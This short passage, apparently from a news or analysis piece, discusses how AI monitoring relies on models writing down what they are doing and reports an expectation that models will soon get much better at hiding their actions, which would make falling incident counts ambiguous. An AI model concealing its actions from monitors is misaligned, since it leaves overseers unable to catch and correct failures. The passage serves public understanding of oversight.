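Learning from failures depends on people seeing them. OpenAI says models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, and much of its monitoring relies on models writing down what they are doing. Duvenaud expects models to become considerably better at hiding their actions within six to 12 months. If he is right, a fall in reported incidents during 2027 could mean either that agents were behaving better or that their developers were catching less. Random audits and reports from victims would help distinguish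 the two, but in 2026 companies had little obligation to provide either.
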